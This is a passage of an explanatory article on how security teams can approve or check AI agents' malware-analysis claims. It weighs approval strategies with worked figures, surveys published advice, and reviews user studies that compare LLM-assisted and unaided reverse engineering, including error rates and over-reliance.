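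Before the agent starts, the analyst should also describe the sample neutrally, because the agent may adopt the verdict that the wording implies. "Find out what this file does" is safer than "Explain how this ransomware works". The analyst should hide earlier reports too, because the agent may reuse their conclusions, much as G DATA's models relied on VirusTotal results. Readers could then mistake a repeated error for independent confirmation.

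Hiding reports seems to conflict with another of Zeltser's tips, to supply threat intelligence newer than the model's training. The analyst can resolve this by giving the agent outside reports only after it has analysed the sample and saved its findings. The analyst can then easily tell which findings came from the sample itself, which Zeltser also recommends checking.

Zeltser offers all of this as practical advice, without measurements of how many errors each rule catches.

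### How much to approve

A team can require approval for every claim, for consequential claims only, or for files it considers risky. To see how much this choice matters, suppose a team receives 50 reports a day. Each report contains 40 claims, eight of them false. Five of the 40 would lead directly to action, such as blocking a domain, and one of those five is false. Checking a claim takes three minutes, and the analyst never makes a mistake.

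| What the analyst checks | Claims checked | Time | False claims left that lead to action | Other false claims left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim | 2,000 | 100 hours | 0 | 0 |
| Claims that lead to action | 250 | 12.5 hours | 0 | 350 |
| Every claim about the ten riskiest files | 400 | 20 hours | 40 | 280 |

Checking everything would occupy more than 12 analysts for a full working day. Checking only the consequential claims takes an eighth of the time and, in theory, prevents every wrongful action. But the team has to identify those claims before anyone has checked them, which is hard. A benign verdict, for instance, is highly consequential because it closes the case, even though it leads to no blocking. A claim about a decryption function may seem minor but support the server address that defenders later block. Checking only the consequential claims also leaves the 350 other false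 claims in the reports, where another team might later copy them into a threat database.

Choosing by file makes sense when a few files matter far more than the rest, as they might during a break-in. But if the team uses the agent's own verdict to measure risk, malware that the agent clears will never reach an analyst. Project Ire, for example, failed to flag about three-quarters of the malware in its harder test.

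Checking a random sample of cleared files would give the team some idea of how much malware it is missing. If p is the share of malware among the cleared files, the chance of finding none in 100 random files is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p = 3%. A team that finds no malware in 100 files can therefore be fairly confident that the true share is below 3%. Among 10,000 cleared files, that could still mean up to 300 pieces of malware.

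The rules can also be combined. Checking every claim about the ten riskiest files and only the consequential claims about the other 40 would take 30 hours and leave no false claim that leads to action. But these figures all depend on the analyst catching every false claim they check. An analyst who caught 70% would miss 15 of the 50 consequential false claims, even after checking every claim.

### Stated practice and published advice

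Security teams have said little in public about their approval rules. According to *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (Zorz, 2026), the threat intelligence team at HUMAN Security, a company that investigates online fraud, has a person review every conclusion before it goes out.

Microsoft's experts review files that automated systems can't classify, so the company chooses what people review at least partly by file. It does not say whether a person approved the decision to block one malware sample after Ire presented evidence against it.

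These descriptions of practice are less useful than a written procedure. An outsider can't tell from them what a reviewer must open before approving a claim or how often reviewers reject one.

The other rules are advice. Zeltser's guide tells analysts to confirm each "important" claim with another method. *Agentic AI for Malware Analysis*, a page from the sandbox vendor VMRay, recommends that the analyst steer the agent and validate its findings along the way. G DATA sets a stricter standard for published research, in which named authors are accountable for every word and can always decide not to publish. G DATA also warns against treating repetition as confirmation, because news sites may repeat a flawed malware report and make it seem more credible without having examined the file.

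Public bodies have so far offered general guidance. The *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that AI can give "confident yet incorrect answers". It advises organisations to keep evaluating whether AI tools are mature enough for their needs. Its overview of AI in cyber defence lists automated lockdown as a possible use but includes no approval step for malware findings.

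According to the National Law Review, a legal publication, the NIST draft emphasises human oversight of actions involving AI. NIST discussed the draft at a workshop in January 2026 to prepare the next version. A security team following the draft would still have to decide which malware claims need a person's approval.

### Forty-eight people and two programs

All these rules assume that the analyst will notice a false claim. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how safe that assumption is. The study included 24 novices, who averaged two years' experience in reverse engineering, and 24 experts, who averaged six. Each person analysed a server with its own communication protocol and an encrypted file manager. Neither program was malware, and each had only 26 functions.

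Participants worked in IDA Pro and could not run the programs. For one of the two programs, chosen at random, they could also use a language model to summarise functions, suggest names, look for vulnerabilities or answer questions. They then explained in writing how to obtain a secret stored by each program. Two researchers scored each explanation out of eight, and the understanding rate was this score divided by the time taken. Someone who earned five points in 65 minutes would have a rate of about 0.08 points per minute.

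With the model, novices' average rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07, which brought them level with experts. Basque and colleagues report the increase as 98% before rounding, but its size is uncertain because another passage in the paper gives novices' unaided rate as 0.06. Experts' rates hardly changed. With the model, experts got through standard algorithms such as Base64 decoding much faster but spent longer on two functions that used custom logic.

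Experts took an average of 65 minutes on the server and 69 on the file manager, while novices took 71 and 70. These averages combine the sessions with and without the model, so they don't show how much time it saved.

Twenty of the 96 explanations described something false about the program. Ten came from people using the model and ten from people working alone, or 21% of the explanations in each group. People make mistakes without AI too, so an analyst's approval doesn't guarantee that a report is correct.

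The model did introduce a different kind of error. Three participants reported a nonexistent buffer overflow, a bug in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Each had asked the model to look for vulnerabilities and believed its false answer, which concerned a different function in each case. They spent at least 231% more time than average on those functions. Nobody working without the model made this kind of error.

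Other participants did catch false suggestions, including one expert who rejected the model's claim about a different memory bug. But the study does not report how many false suggestions participants saw, so the share they caught is unknown. People who used the vulnerability feature more also scored lower overall, perhaps partly because someone who is stuck has more reason to ask for help.

Apvrille and Nakov (2025), in *Malware analysis assisted by AI with R2AI*, reached a more favourable conclusion using real malware for Linux and internet-connected devices. They found that AI-assisted analysis was as good as or better than unaided analysis, despite a few errors. It was also clearly faster, even counting the time spent making sense of the model's hallucinations and exaggerations. But they stress that an experienced analyst had to guide the model constantly, so we can infer little from their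 result about an analyst who sees only the finished report.

### Reading an answer before forming one

Over-reliance is harder to measure than a wrong answer because the person may not notice it. One expert in the study by Basque and colleagues admitted working faster and less carefully with the model, and sometimes missing important details as a result. Another worried that novices would get through many programs without understanding them. An analyst at G DATA similarly fears that people may take malware reports as fact now that they are so easy to produce.

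Participants who added more function and variable names, comments and data types by hand tended to understand the program better. The model's additions showed no such link. Basque and colleagues suggest that people have to commit to an idea of what the code does when they choose a name, and skip this step when they accept the model's. Understanding could also come first, because someone who already understands the code will find it easier to name.

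If their explanation is right, reading through a list of claims is a poor way to check them before approval. Analysts may also find what they expect, as SentinelLABS's agents might. For the few claims that matter most, the analyst could open the cited function and write down what it does before reading the agent's claim. This would take longer, and none of these studies has tested whether it catches more errors.

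Participants' opinions about what helped were also unreliable. Many experts rated the model's features as useful, although their measured performance barely improved. A team should therefore test whether approval works, for instance by planting known false claims in a few reports and counting how many the analyst catches. Catching 14 of 20 is a rate of 70%, but with so few claims the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%.

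Basque and colleagues used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o. Doria and colleagues gave the same two programs to newer models working alone, and three of the models scored within one point of the best human participants on a seven-point scale.

| | Score on the server | Score on the file manager |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
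| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |

The three models took about 11 minutes per program. The ten people with the highest understanding rates on each program took 75 minutes on the server and 47 on the file manager. The scores count only the correct facts in a report, so a model could score highly and still add false claims. The programs were also much smaller than most malware and did nothing to hide their code.

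The middle group of participants understood much less of these programs than the best models did, and the same may be true of many real reviewers, which complicates approval. Checking one claim at a known address is easier than working out a whole program, so a reviewer doesn't need to understand as much as the model. But reviewers who know less rely more on good citations and on scripts they can run.

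In the same study, human participants kept rereading functions, while the strongest agents jumped around the program and seldom looked at the same code twice. An analyst who rereads a function with later findings in mind might spot a mistake that the agent never went back to.

### When the expert is wrong

Sometimes the analyst is wrong to object. Mike Walker of Microsoft recalled cases where Project Ire was right and the expert was wrong, and he concluded from them that people and AI have complementary strengths.

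If the expert had made the final decision, Microsoft might have discarded those correct findings. An approval rule should require a reason for each rejection, as SentinelLABS does for its reviewing agents. "I've never seen malware do this" is a weak reason, particularly for a new technique. "The function only writes to the registry" is better because someone else can open the function and check. When the agent and the analyst still disagree about an important claim, a second analyst could examine the code without knowing who made which argument.

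Tired analysts are more likely to make wrong decisions. Microsoft reports that analysts often suffer from error and alert fatigue, and that there is no easy way to compare how different people review threats. An analyst near the end of a long queue might approve a false claim because it sounds right or reject a true one because it looks unfamiliar. Reviewing fewer claims more carefully could therefore catch more errors than sending every claim to the same tired person.

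Walker didn't say how many times the expert and Ire disagreed, and he gave no details of the cases. He also didn't say how often the expert was right and Ire was wrong, so his account doesn't show which of the two a team should trust more when they disagree.
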